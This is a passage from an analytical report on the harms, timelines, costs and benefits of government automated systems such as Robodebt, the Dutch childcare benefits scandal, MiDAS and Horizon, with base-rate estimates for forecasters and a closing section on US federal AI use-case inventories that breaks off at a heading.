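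The county published its methods and commissioned outside evaluations, which is rare. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University reported in 2019 that, after the launch, a modestly larger share of the children whom screeners sent for investigation needed help. They also found that the county opened cases for Black and white children at more similar rates.

Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) used a technical fault that had made the tool show some wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow those. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points if the county had relied on the score alone, compared with 9 points when screeners made the decisions. Screeners therefore made the outcomes fairer than the score alone would have, which raises the question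 of how much the tool added.

The main dispute is about what the score predicts. Removing a child is a decision by the authorities, not a measure of abuse, so a model trained on removals learns which families the authorities have tended to separate. Poor families also appear more often in public records than families who pay for private treatment, and critics argue that the tool wrongly treats those records as signs of danger. Supporters reply that screeners without the tool saw the same records, but less completely and with less time to read them. Oregon stopped using its own tool, which was partly modelled on Allegheny's, in 2022 after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool.

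## Harm to the public: how often, how it happened and how long it lasted

The evidence on whether Allegheny's tool has wronged families is mixed. The evidence of harm is much clearer in five other cases. In each, courts, official inquiries or economists have established that a government computer system wrongly deprived thousands of people of money, benefits or liberty.

### Five systems and what they did

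Australia's welfare agency used a scheme called Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme compared the fortnightly earnings people had declared with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and recalculated the benefits. But the law based benefits on actual earnings in each fortnight, so averaging created debts for people with irregular work.

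Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The software spreads the year's earnings of A$15,600 evenly over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$600 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, it calculates that each of the 13 payments was A$200 too high. The agency then demands A$2,600 plus a 10% penalty, although the student owes nothing.

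In *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee estimated that the Robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million. A judge has since approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, or about A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

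The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both software and a harsh rule. The tax authority used software to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with high scores. It also stopped payments to groups of parents who used a childminding agency that was under suspicion. A parent who could not document a small part of the costs had to repay the entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court, the Council of State, abandoned this all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019, and the tax authority dropped the scoring model in 2020. Rights for Children's *Public sector 'AI' fail*, a campaign page, dates the algorithm to 2013 and puts the number of accused parents at about 30,000.

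Far more people than that applied for compensation. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications, and recognised victims had received an average of €40,400 and a minimum of €30,000, according to a document of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that it had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation. The number of people paid is not a reliable count of victims. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. The state's liability may still grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin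 and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a November ruling that held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in October 2013. When a claim conflicted with an employer's records, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Claimants who missed the ten-day deadline could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and took wages and tax refunds to collect the debt. MiDAS also sometimes spread earnings evenly across weeks, as Robodebt did.

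The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong, about half the error rate of the software alone. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

Under a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion, a group of companies led by IBM replaced Indiana's local caseworkers with call centres and scanned documents. From October 2007 the new system, which did not score applicants, handled applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If a page went missing or an applicant missed a phone appointment, the office could record a "failure to cooperate" and close the case. The state's supreme court ruled in 2012 that the denial notices gave too little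 information about what was missing.

The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer measured the effect in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023). Indiana had switched about two-thirds of its counties, in stages, before the governor cancelled the contract, so they could use linked records for nearly 3 million recipients to compare counties that had switched with counties that had not. One year after a county switched, enrolment was 15% lower for food stamps, 24% lower for cash assistance and 4% lower for Medicaid. People who lost benefits at renewal tended to be needier, so it is unlikely that the system was mainly removing people who did not qualify. Much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the automated system had gone.

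Britain's Horizon system kept the accounts of post office branches, most of them run by independent postmasters under contract. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The state-owned Post Office treated these shortfalls as real, made postmasters pay them and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimated that courts across the United Kingdom had convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, and counted about 10,000 eligible claimants for redress. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry's chair could not establish the cause of those deaths but called the link a real possibility.

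| System | People affected | Money demanded or withheld | Start | First documented warning | Harmful practice ended | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 | A$1.73 billion in debts | Early 2015 (pilot) | November 2014, legal advice | November 2019 | A$746 million in refunds; A$112 million and A$475 million in class actions |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | About 30,000 parents accused, by one count | Often a parent's whole allowance | 2013 (scoring) | March 2017, internal memo | October 2019 | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
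| MiDAS, Michigan | About 44,000 false findings | Benefits plus up to four times their value | October 2013 | April 2015, lawsuit | August 2015 | About $21 million in refunds; $20 million settlement |
| Welfare eligibility, Indiana | Enrolment 4% to 24% lower | Benefits lost, no total | October 2007 | Spring 2008, public complaints | October 2009 | No general scheme; IBM had to pay the state $78 million |
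| Horizon, UK | About 1,000 convicted; about 10,000 eligible claimants | From tens of pounds to a postmaster's livelihood | September 1999 | Before September 1999, supplier's staff | Autumn 2013 (Post Office prosecutions) | More than £1 billion by mid-2025 |

The table gives when the harmful practice ended rather than when the system closed, because post offices still use a version of Horizon. For Michigan and Indiana, it gives the earliest clear public warning, though staff probably knew of problems sooner.

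### From first warning to stop

In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, the earliest warnings came from insiders. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that lawyers advised Australia's social services department in November 2014, before the first pilot began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that payments would be calculated as before.

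Sandra Palmen, a specialist at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo in March 2017 advising compensation for the parents in one group investigation. According to the record of a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the tax authority did not follow the advice, and the memo surfaced only during a parliamentary inquiry in 2020. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, agreed that quicker action on the memo could have prevented much misery. Palmen has since become the state secretary in charge of compensation. According to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, she hopes to finish the work by the end of 2027, more than ten years after her memo.

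The time from the first documented warning to the stop was about four months in Michigan, a year and a half in Indiana, two years and seven months in the Netherlands, five years in Australia and 14 years at the Post Office. The median is two years and seven months. The mean is nearly five years because the Post Office delay was so long. With only five cases, the median is very uncertain. If they were a random sample of such failures, there would be a 94% chance (1 − 2 × 0.5^5) that the true median lies between the shortest and longest delays, four months and 14 years.

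The typical delay across all faulty systems is probably shorter than in these cases, because an agency that acts on the first warning seldom faces a public inquiry.

The length of the delay also depends on which warning it is counted from. For Robodebt, it is five years from the 2014 legal advice. It is just under three years from December 2016, when the national council of welfare organisations wrote to the minister about false debts and newspapers began reporting many examples. It is two months from September 2019, when the government's second most senior law officer advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

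In between, the government passed up several chances to stop the scheme. A committee recommended a pause in June 2017, but the government did not adopt the proposal, according to the Australian Senate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, had concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers cited that conclusion for two years whenever anyone questioned the scheme, so the Ombudsman's review probably delayed its end. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have ended the scheme long before the court ruling.

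Name changes can also make forecasts misleading. Services Australia, the successor agency, lists four names for successive versions of Robodebt. A forecasting question about the "Online Compliance Intervention" would have resolved as "closed" while the agency continued to average incomes under another name.

For a forecasting question about harm, the date of the first official finding matters more than the date the system was stopped. The first finding came about three years after launch in Michigan, four in the Netherlands, four and a half in Indiana, nearly five in Australia and 20 in Britain, where the High Court ruled in 2019. A five-year window would have included four of these five findings, two of them only just, while a three-year window would have included one at most.

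### How one rule produces thousands of errors

All five agencies blamed gaps in their own records on the people involved. Australia treated a mismatch as an overpayment, and Michigan treated one as fraud. Indiana treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, and the Post Office treated a shortfall as theft. Many gaps have innocent causes, such as seasonal work, a lost fax or a software fault, but none of the agencies had to rule these out before acting.

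The person then had to prove the agency wrong. Under Robodebt, the agency asked people for payslips from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Its letters deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 the agency had used averaging for 76% of the people in the online scheme, 99,404 in all, according to the royal commission's overview, which is reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Postmasters had an even harder task, because the evidence that could clear them was on the supplier's computers.

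Automation also removed the limit that staff time had set on how many cases could be checked. The Australian agency had matched tax records for years, but its officers checked only the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years to check at the old pace. In late 2016 the agency increased its letters to about 20,000 a week, and Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* reports that at least 200,000 people were affected within five months.

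Extending a check from suspicious cases to everybody also makes each accusation less reliable, even if the check stays the same. Suppose a check catches 80% of real overpayments and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims. If 300 of 1,000 suspicious files contain overpayments, it flags 240 files correctly and 70 wrongly, so 77% of its flags are correct. If 30 of 1,000 ordinary claimants have overpayments, it flags 24 correctly and 97 wrongly, so only 20% are correct. An agency that has tested a check only on suspicious files will therefore greatly underestimate the share of its flags that are wrong when it applies the check to everybody.

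Staff and courts gave the computer's output more credit than it deserved. From 2000, English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office told courts that Horizon's data was wholly reliable. Some of this was worse than misplaced trust, since the inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. In Australia, the planned savings depended on accepting averaged income figures.

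Finally, the agencies settled each complaint separately. Members of Australia's administrative tribunal set aside a number of Robodebts because averaging could not prove a debt. The agency corrected those people's files but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When one woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it to zero to try to end the case without a ruling. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify significant tribunal rulings, report them to senior staff and publish them. In Britain, postmasters began to see the pattern in their cases after they formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued together.

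### Simple rules did most of the damage

Only the Dutch system included a model that learned from data, and it selected applications for checking. The all-or-nothing rule caused most of the financial damage there. Robodebt needed only division, MiDAS relied on cross-checks and deadlines, Indiana's system moved documents around, and Horizon had ordinary software faults. Forecasts of harm from AI should also draw on the record of simple automated systems, because a reference class restricted to machine learning would leave out most of the known victims.

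A more accurate model is only a partial safeguard if it also handles many more cases. Officers who review 20,000 cases a year and get 5% wrong make 1,000 mistakes. Software that handles 20,000 cases a week and gets 1% wrong makes about 10,400 mistakes a year. AI could raise the volume further, because an agent can find a mismatch, write the letter and start the deductions without human involvement. But it can also read payslips and free-text explanations that a fixed rule ignores, which might clear many people before they receive a demand.

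Agencies could also use AI to search thousands of complaints for a common cause, which would help most where nobody has noticed the pattern. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, however, people in or close to the agency noticed the problem early, but managers had reasons to continue that better detection would not change, and they did not act.

### Putting bounds on the harm rate

These cases are famous because they became scandals, and nobody has counted all comparable systems. A forecaster can still bound the rate by dividing the number of known serious harms in one country by an estimate of how many of its automated systems affect people's rights to payments, permits or services.

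The Netherlands is the best candidate for estimating how often government algorithms cause serious harm, because it has a national algorithm register. Harm counts as serious here if an official finding or sound study showed that a system wrongly cost at least 1,000 people money or benefits. Two Dutch cases clearly qualify: the childcare scandal and the student finance agency's use of a risk profile to choose which students to check for grant fraud. Researchers found that the profile indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and in 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The fraud-detection system SyRI does not count, because the court did not find that anyone had lost a benefit.

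The register listed 653 "impactful" algorithms in June 2026. That label covers more than entitlements, the register is incomplete, and some harms are probably still unknown. The three estimates below make different assumptions about these three problems, and all the shares are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 653 that affect entitlements | All | Half | A quarter |
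| Share of such systems that the register covers | Half | Three-quarters | All |
| Estimated systems | 1,306 | 435 | 163 |
| Share of serious harms already known | All | Half | One in five |
| Estimated serious harms | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Harm rate | 0.2% | 0.9% | 6% |

A reasonable middle estimate is thus that about 1% of systems harm the public, with a range of 0.2% to 6%. This is a rate over a system's life, not per year, since the known harms built up over roughly a decade. The range is wide mainly because the share of undiscovered harms is unknown.

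The register leaves out most systems that closed before it existed, which biases the rates upward. If agencies had retired as many systems as they now list, every rate in the table would halve. A looser definition of harm that included SyRI and the probation service's faulty tool would double the rate. Inspectors criticised that tool but did not find that anyone had wrongly lost their liberty. The choice of country also affects the rate. Dutch governments built the register largely in response to the childcare scandal, so the country with the best count of systems also has an unusually bad case.

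British data don't narrow the range much. Anna Dent's 2024 briefing for Promising Trouble on automation cites a register of 55 automated government systems kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Even if none of the 55 had caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 5% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/55) = 0.053). Only one of the 55 was highly transparent, so for most of them a lack of reported harm probably means nobody has looked.

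The rate should also differ with a system's size and power. Most of the systems in the Dutch estimate are local tools or help staff set priorities. If only 30 of the 435 could stop payments or raise debts for people across the country, and both known cases came from that group, its rate would be 2 in 30, or about 7%. The figure of 30 is invented, but a forecaster judging a national debt-recovery system should start well above 1%.

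### How much harm stays hidden

The known cases are probably only a small part of the harm. It took years of organisation and litigation to establish what Horizon had done. Public bodies often refuse to describe their systems, saying this would help fraudsters, and Dent describes a council whose supplier would not explain why its software rated claims as high or low risk. Someone who loses a benefit through a bad rule will usually take it for an individual misfortune. Indiana's losses were especially hard to see, because people who drop off the rolls leave no disputed debt behind. Wu and Meyer could measure the loss only because Indiana had left a third of its counties on the old system and they had access to millions of linked records. Few governments that have moved welfare applications online have had a similar study. Harm from systems launched since 2021 may also be too recent to have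 produced a ruling.

One argument that such disasters are rare exceptions is that the Australian agency behind Robodebt had previously matched the same tax data for years, with officers checking the results, without causing a comparable scandal. Mass errors are also hard to hide once an agency sends demands for money, and Robodebt was national news within about three months of its full launch. And each disaster needed several things to go wrong together. If the five steps in the mechanism were independent and each were present in 40% of systems, all five would occur together in about 1% (0.4^5). The true share would be higher because the steps aren't independent. An agency under pressure to save money is likely to shift the burden of proof, cut staff checks and resist complaints all at once.

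The argument that harmful systems are rare exceptions is more convincing for large systems that take money from people, since victims have a document to show a journalist or a lawyer. Most such harms probably surface within about ten years, and it seems fair to assume that half are already known. The argument is much weaker for wrongful denials and small local tools. The share of systems that have wronged somebody must therefore be far higher than 1%. A forecaster who is asked whether a city's benefits tool will wrongly cost at least one resident money should start out nearly certain that it will, but will probably never see the evidence to settle the question.

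## Promised dates, costs and benefits compared with results

When officials announce a new system, they usually give a date, a budget and an expected benefit. These promises are on record, so a forecaster can compare them with what happened, even though much of the harm from government systems stays hidden.

### All British services online by 2005

The British government's deadline for putting its services online was the end of 2005. Departments had 63% of services online at the end of 2002 (Hansard, 2003) and 66% in January 2004 (Hansard, 2004). By December 2004 the share was 75%, and the government had downgraded the target to an "aspiration" (Public Finance, *Whitehall focus Full e-government not ready by 2005*, 2004).

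At the average pace of those two years, six percentage points a year, about 81% of services would have been online by the deadline. The Cabinet Office forecast 96% because departments expected only 26 of the 657 services they considered suitable to miss the deadline. It repeated this forecast in its *Autumn Performance Report 2005* (2005). The National Audit Office judged in *Government on the internet* (2007) that departments had made good progress towards the target. Departments spent about £6 billion on new IT services between 2000 and 2005.

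English councils had a similar target. According to Public Finance's *Town halls manage to e-enable 97% of services* (2006), the ministry in charge announced that councils had met it by e-enabling 97% of services, but that figure included services people could reach by phone.

Most British people did not use online government services. In 2003 an MP told Parliament that one in ten had used them, compared with half of Canadians. The Cabinet Office's 2005 figures show that 27% of the population looked up information on government websites, 7% downloaded forms and 6% submitted applications. The government's target also required high use of "key services". The Cabinet Office chose 37 fairly mature services and judged that 25 had achieved this and the other 12 were on track. It set no common threshold for high use and said that even 3–5% could count as high for a new service with a hesitant audience.

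The Public Accounts Committee's *Sixteenth Report* blamed the target, along with the general move online, for years of uncoordinated growth in government websites. The government did not know how many websites it had, and the auditors thought there might be 2,500. By mid-2007 officials had reviewed 951 that they considered surplus and decided to close 551.

### Dubai's documents on blockchain by 2020

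In October 2016 Dubai's government announced that it would move all its documents onto blockchain and go paperless by 2020. It expected to save 25 million hours of document processing a year, according to GovInsider's *Dubai to move all government documents onto Blockchain*.

In January 2020 the city announced that it had kept its promise, but it now described the promise as "building a thriving Blockchain ecosystem" and making Dubai the world capital of the technology. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai Announces Achievements of Dubai Blockchain Strategy 2020* (2020), mentions 24 uses still in progress. Smart Dubai's *Dubai Blockchain Strategy 2020 Achievements Report* lists the same 24 but marks 15 as "fully implemented" and 9 as "under implementation". Several are private ventures, including a cryptocurrency exchange, a property developer's loyalty scheme and two hotels'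 digital wallets. Neither publication includes a figure for hours saved.

The achievements report also describes the original aim as conducting "applicable" government transactions on blockchain. A forecaster could not have resolved a question worded that way, because the city itself decides which transactions are applicable. Dubai did better on the paperless half of the promise, declaring its government paperless in December 2021, about a year late, in Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed Dubai has become the world's first paperless government*. A government can therefore reach the practical goal without the technology that was supposed to deliver it.

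### How often governments meet their dates

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many technology targets governments meet by the promised date. The five below are well documented, but they are not a random sample.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of dealings with the UK government possible electronically | 2002 | Substantially met by 1999 |
| All suitable UK central services online | End of 2005 | 96%, by a forecast made that autumn |
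| All main English council services available electronically | End of 2005 | 97%, counting phone access |
| Payment cards for food stamps in every US state | October 2002 | Last states finished in 2004 |
| All Dubai government documents on blockchain | 2020 | 15 of 24 chosen uses complete, several of them private |

The governments met one target in five on time, or three in five if 96% counts as success. The target they met early was the easiest, since the National Audit Office found in 1999 that a quarter of transactions could already take place electronically. The word "all" matters a great deal in a forecasting question, because "Will 90% of services be online?" and "Will all services be online?" would probably have had opposite answers in Britain in 2005.

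Data on individual projects are better. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public-sector IT projects, largely from American federal records. The median project took 24% longer than planned. *Double Whammy* (2013), an earlier paper on the same project data, puts the figure at 55%. If the median project is at least 24% late, more than half of projects miss their date. A starting probability of about 30% that a new system will launch on its announced date seems reasonable, though the exact figure is a judgement.

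### A few projects cause most of the cost overrun

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compares the budgets and final costs of 1,471 IT projects, 92% of them at public agencies. The average project cost $167 million and went 27% over budget. But one project in six went over budget by 200% and over schedule by almost 70%, on average.

The one-sixth of projects that overran by an average of 200% account for the entire average overrun of 27%. They add 33 percentage points to the average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. A planner who adds 27% to every budget will therefore give most projects too much and those with very large overruns far too little.

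The typical project among the 1,355 public projects had no cost overrun, but 18% went more than 25% over budget, with a median overrun of 130%. The share of projects with these large overruns was 21% for e-government and 41% for data management, and the average risk rose by 4.2 percentage points for each extra year a project was due to last. The typical overrun of zero makes the agencies' record look somewhat better than it was. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of all public IT projects had lost an average of 75% of their budget in the previous four years, and a project that spends little because it lost its funding has probably delivered less too.

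*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from American federal agencies and half from companies, and has both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what was estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate. The worst overrun was on a small piece of customised software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

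### What a heavy tail is

Cost overruns have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to dominate the average. If 99 projects finish exactly on budget and one costs 280 times its budget, the projects cost 3.8 times their budgets on average. By contrast, adding a person 250 cm tall to a group of 100 adults who average 170 cm raises the average height by less than 1 cm.

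In the 2022 data, 1,870 of the 4,677 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (11%) cost more than twice their budget. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) gave these counts after the original article had described the 495 as 26.5% of observations. They are 26.5% of the projects that went over budget, so using that figure as the risk that a new project would double its budget would overestimate the risk by a factor of two and a half.

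Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that overruns in the tail fit a power law. Under their estimate, the chance that a project goes past x times its budget, given that it has already passed twice its budget, is:

(2 / x)^1.3

Every time x doubles, the chance falls to about 41% of what it was, however large x already is. Under a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance falls much faster. The table compares the fitted power law with a bell curve that is centred on the budget and has the same share of projects above twice the budget.

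| Final cost | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times budget | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 4 times | 0.009% | 4.3% |
| More than 10 times | Practically zero | 1.3% |
| More than 20 times | Practically zero | 0.5% |

A manager who assumed a bell curve would expect a fourfold overrun in about one project in 11,000, but the power law predicts one in 23. The power law may still underestimate the largest overruns, since the data contained more overruns above ten times the budget than it predicts.

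By the same estimate, projects that pass twice their budget end up, on average, at about 8.7 times their budget (2 × 1.3 / 0.3). They make up 10.6% of all projects, so they account for about 0.9 of the mean of 1.8, or roughly half.

A few extreme projects can make the average cost overrun unreliable as well as unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg's group found an average overrun of 27% in 2011 and 80% in 2022, while the typical project stayed on budget in both the 2012 and 2022 data. The samples differ, but a few extreme projects can also move an average that far. For the upper part of the tail, the group's estimates imply a distribution with no finite average, so adding more projects wouldn't make the average stable.

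A reference class of 25 projects, the usual minimum, will often contain no extreme cost overruns. The chance that none of the 25 cost more than ten times its budget is about 72% (0.987^25), and the chance that none cost more than four times its budget is about 33%. An agency that reviews 25 of its own projects and finds that none cost more than double its budget has learned little about how large the next overrun could be.

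### How much weight the cost data can bear

The overruns are probably worse than these figures suggest. Only 29 of the 367 companies contacted supplied data, and companies that keep good records and are willing to share them probably manage projects better than others. The data also exclude cancelled projects, which usually had serious problems. However, the ratio of actual to estimated cost could exaggerate overruns, because it depends on the estimate as well as the project, a weakness Eveleens and Verhoef also found in the Standish figures. The largest overrun, 280-fold, was on a $1,500 project and would not threaten a ministry's finances. But overruns had similar tails among small, medium and large projects, so large projects also risk extreme overruns.

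Public projects cost a mean of 2.1 times their estimates, against 1.4 for private ones, but the medians were nearly the same (1.0 and 0.9). The mean is a poor basis for comparison here, for the reason just given. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the tails of the federal and company data, and in 2011 they had also found little difference between public agencies and companies. A forecaster can therefore use both kinds of project to estimate cost risk, without adding extra risk for government projects.

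Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the tail of very large cost overruns to connections between parts of a system. In their explanation, trouble in one component creates extra work in the components that depend on it, and in turn in those that depend on them. They simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each, starting an overrun in one random component and letting it spread along the connections. Total costs followed a power law. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce the tail, but it is not evidence that it did, because the team chose the connections, including one component linked to 75 others. If the explanation is right, a stand-alone tool should carry less risk than one that has to exchange data with a dozen old registers.

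For a system with a budget of £10 million, these figures give a 60% chance of finishing on or under budget, an 11% chance of costing more than £20 million and about a 1% chance of passing £100 million. In practice an agency might cancel the project long before it reached £100 million, so some of what would have been the largest overruns will be recorded as abandoned projects.

### Field experiments on digital reforms

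To measure a reform's benefits, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The best method is to introduce the reform in randomly chosen places first and compare them with places still waiting.

Officials in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were stealing part of the wages paid on a public work scheme and of the pensions paid to people too poor and frail to work. The state introduced a payment card system that identified recipients by biometrics, such as fingerprints, and had locally hired bank staff pay them in their villages. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) worked with the state to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received the system.

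Workers collected their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Leakage, the share of spending that never reached recipients, fell by 12.7 percentage points (41%) in the work scheme and by 2.8 points (47%) in pensions. Workers' households therefore earned 24% more from the work scheme, although the government spent no more on it. The work scheme's share of the system cost $4 million a year. The time workers saved was worth about $4.5 million a year, and the fall in leakage was worth $38.5 million a year.

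The state achieved this with only about half of payments going through the cards after two years. Senior officials had wanted all of them to. This was still quick for such a reform, since the United States took more than 15 years to convert all Social Security payments to electronic transfers. A forecaster who asked whether coverage would be complete after two years would have recorded a failure, even though the reform was clearly worthwhile.

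The size of the trial matters too, because results from small pilots often fail to hold at larger scale. Muralidharan and colleagues cite an Indian scheme to monitor nurses' attendance. Once the government took over from a charity, people with an interest in the old system undermined the scheme.

### When the same technology excluded people

The government of Jharkhand, another Indian state, required biometric checks before households could collect subsidised food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied this requirement using a randomised experiment and later policy changes. The checks alone did not reduce leakage on average, but they cut benefits by about 10% for the 23% of recipients who had not previously registered an ID. Officials then began using the transaction records to work out how much grain shops should still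 have in stock, and reduced deliveries accordingly. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

The state also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist or did not qualify. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that in the economists' sample survey close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

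In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors argue that Muralidharan and colleagues were too kind to the reform. They describe the result as "pain without gain" and point out that the stock calculations, the only part that reduced corruption, did not last long. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their reading. Both sides agree that genuine recipients lost food, but they dispute whether the public got anything in return.

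The two states used similar technology in different ways. In Andhra Pradesh, payments became faster in converted villages even for people without a card, and poor or vulnerable groups were no worse off. In Jharkhand, people had to pass a biometric check to get food. After more than a decade of work on both, Muralidharan and colleagues put safeguards first on their list of advice to governments. Forecasters can judge harm better from what happens to people who fail the check than from the scanner's accuracy.

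### Gains in a different place from the promise

Electronic procurement puts government tenders online so that more firms can find them and bid, which should lower prices. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) tested this on more than 20,000 road contracts in India and more than 14,000 tenders in Indonesia. Regions switched at different times, so the study compared changes in regions that had switched with changes over the same period in regions that had not. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because regions that switched early may have been improving anyway.

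Prices did not fall measurably in India or Indonesia, and in India the team could rule out a drop of more than 2.7%. But quality improved. Independent inspectors graded Indian roads about 12% higher, and in Indonesia the share of construction projects that finished on schedule rose from 5% to 20%. Better contractors, often from outside the region, won more of the work. Before the change, officials in one Indian state had considered only one price bid for 95% of 188 sampled road contracts.

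Firms in Tajikistan had to submit tax declarations to officials in person every month. For *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (2022), Okunogbe and Pouliquen gave randomly chosen firms training and help to file online. Electronic filing cut the time firms spent on taxes by 40%. The working-paper version, *Technology, taxation, and corruption* (2018), reported no significant average effect on taxes or bribes. But firms that had probably been evading tax paid twice as much tax as before, while firms that had probably been honest paid less, apparently because officials had been overcharging them.

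Indiana's welfare automation, which Wu and Meyer also measured against a comparison group, brings the total to six reforms, counting India's and Indonesia's procurement systems separately. Four of the six (67%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 90%) brought a clear gain on at least one important measure. The other two, Jharkhand's checks and Indiana's call centres, left many eligible people worse off.

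The 67% success rate does not apply directly to AI in a European or American agency. Governments that let economists study a reform may run it better than others. Three of the four successes also reduced corruption or collusion, so countries with honest officials have less to gain. The rate also depends on how success is defined. If success in procurement meant lower prices, both procurement reforms would count as failures, and the rate would drop to two in six.

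### An official savings forecast and its audit

The managers of GOV.UK Verify, the British identity service, eventually cut their forecast of its benefits from £873 million to about a quarter of that, and auditors could not reproduce even the lower figure. The original forecast was more than five times what the government had spent on the service by September 2018, while the revised one was only 1.4 times that spending.

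A savings forecast usually multiplies several assumptions, so moderate shortfalls in each combine into a large one. Verify had connected 37% of the planned services by its deadline, and its sign-up success rate was 53% of the target. If benefits are proportional to both, they should be 0.37 × 0.53, or about 20%, of the forecast. This is close to the quarter its managers eventually estimated.

This is one case, and a well-known disappointment, so a quarter is too harsh as a general discount. A forecaster can still apply the method to any official estimate by listing its assumptions and replacing each with what past systems achieved. Suppose an agency expects a chatbot to save £10 million if 80% of callers try it and it resolves 70% of their questions. If similar services reached 40% of callers and resolved 50% of questions, the estimate falls to £3.6 million (10 × 0.5 × 0.71). When the promised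 saving is staff time, as with AI assistants, the list also needs the share of saved minutes that the agency can turn into lower spending or more work done.

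## AI systems in government so far: adoption and retirement

AI has a short record in government, but the United States publishes part of it in a usable form. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines these into one file. The 2025 edition, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 use cases from 41 agencies. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part.

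News reports put about half of these uses in operation or on trial, which is probably too high. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,818 as deployed or piloted. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's file, lists 1,040 deployed, 440 pilots, 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired. Deployed systems and pilots total 1,480, or 41% of the list. Another 338 entries have no recognised stage, and adding them to the 1,480 gives exactly 1,818, so the published figure seems to include these entries.

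### Why 9% understates retirement

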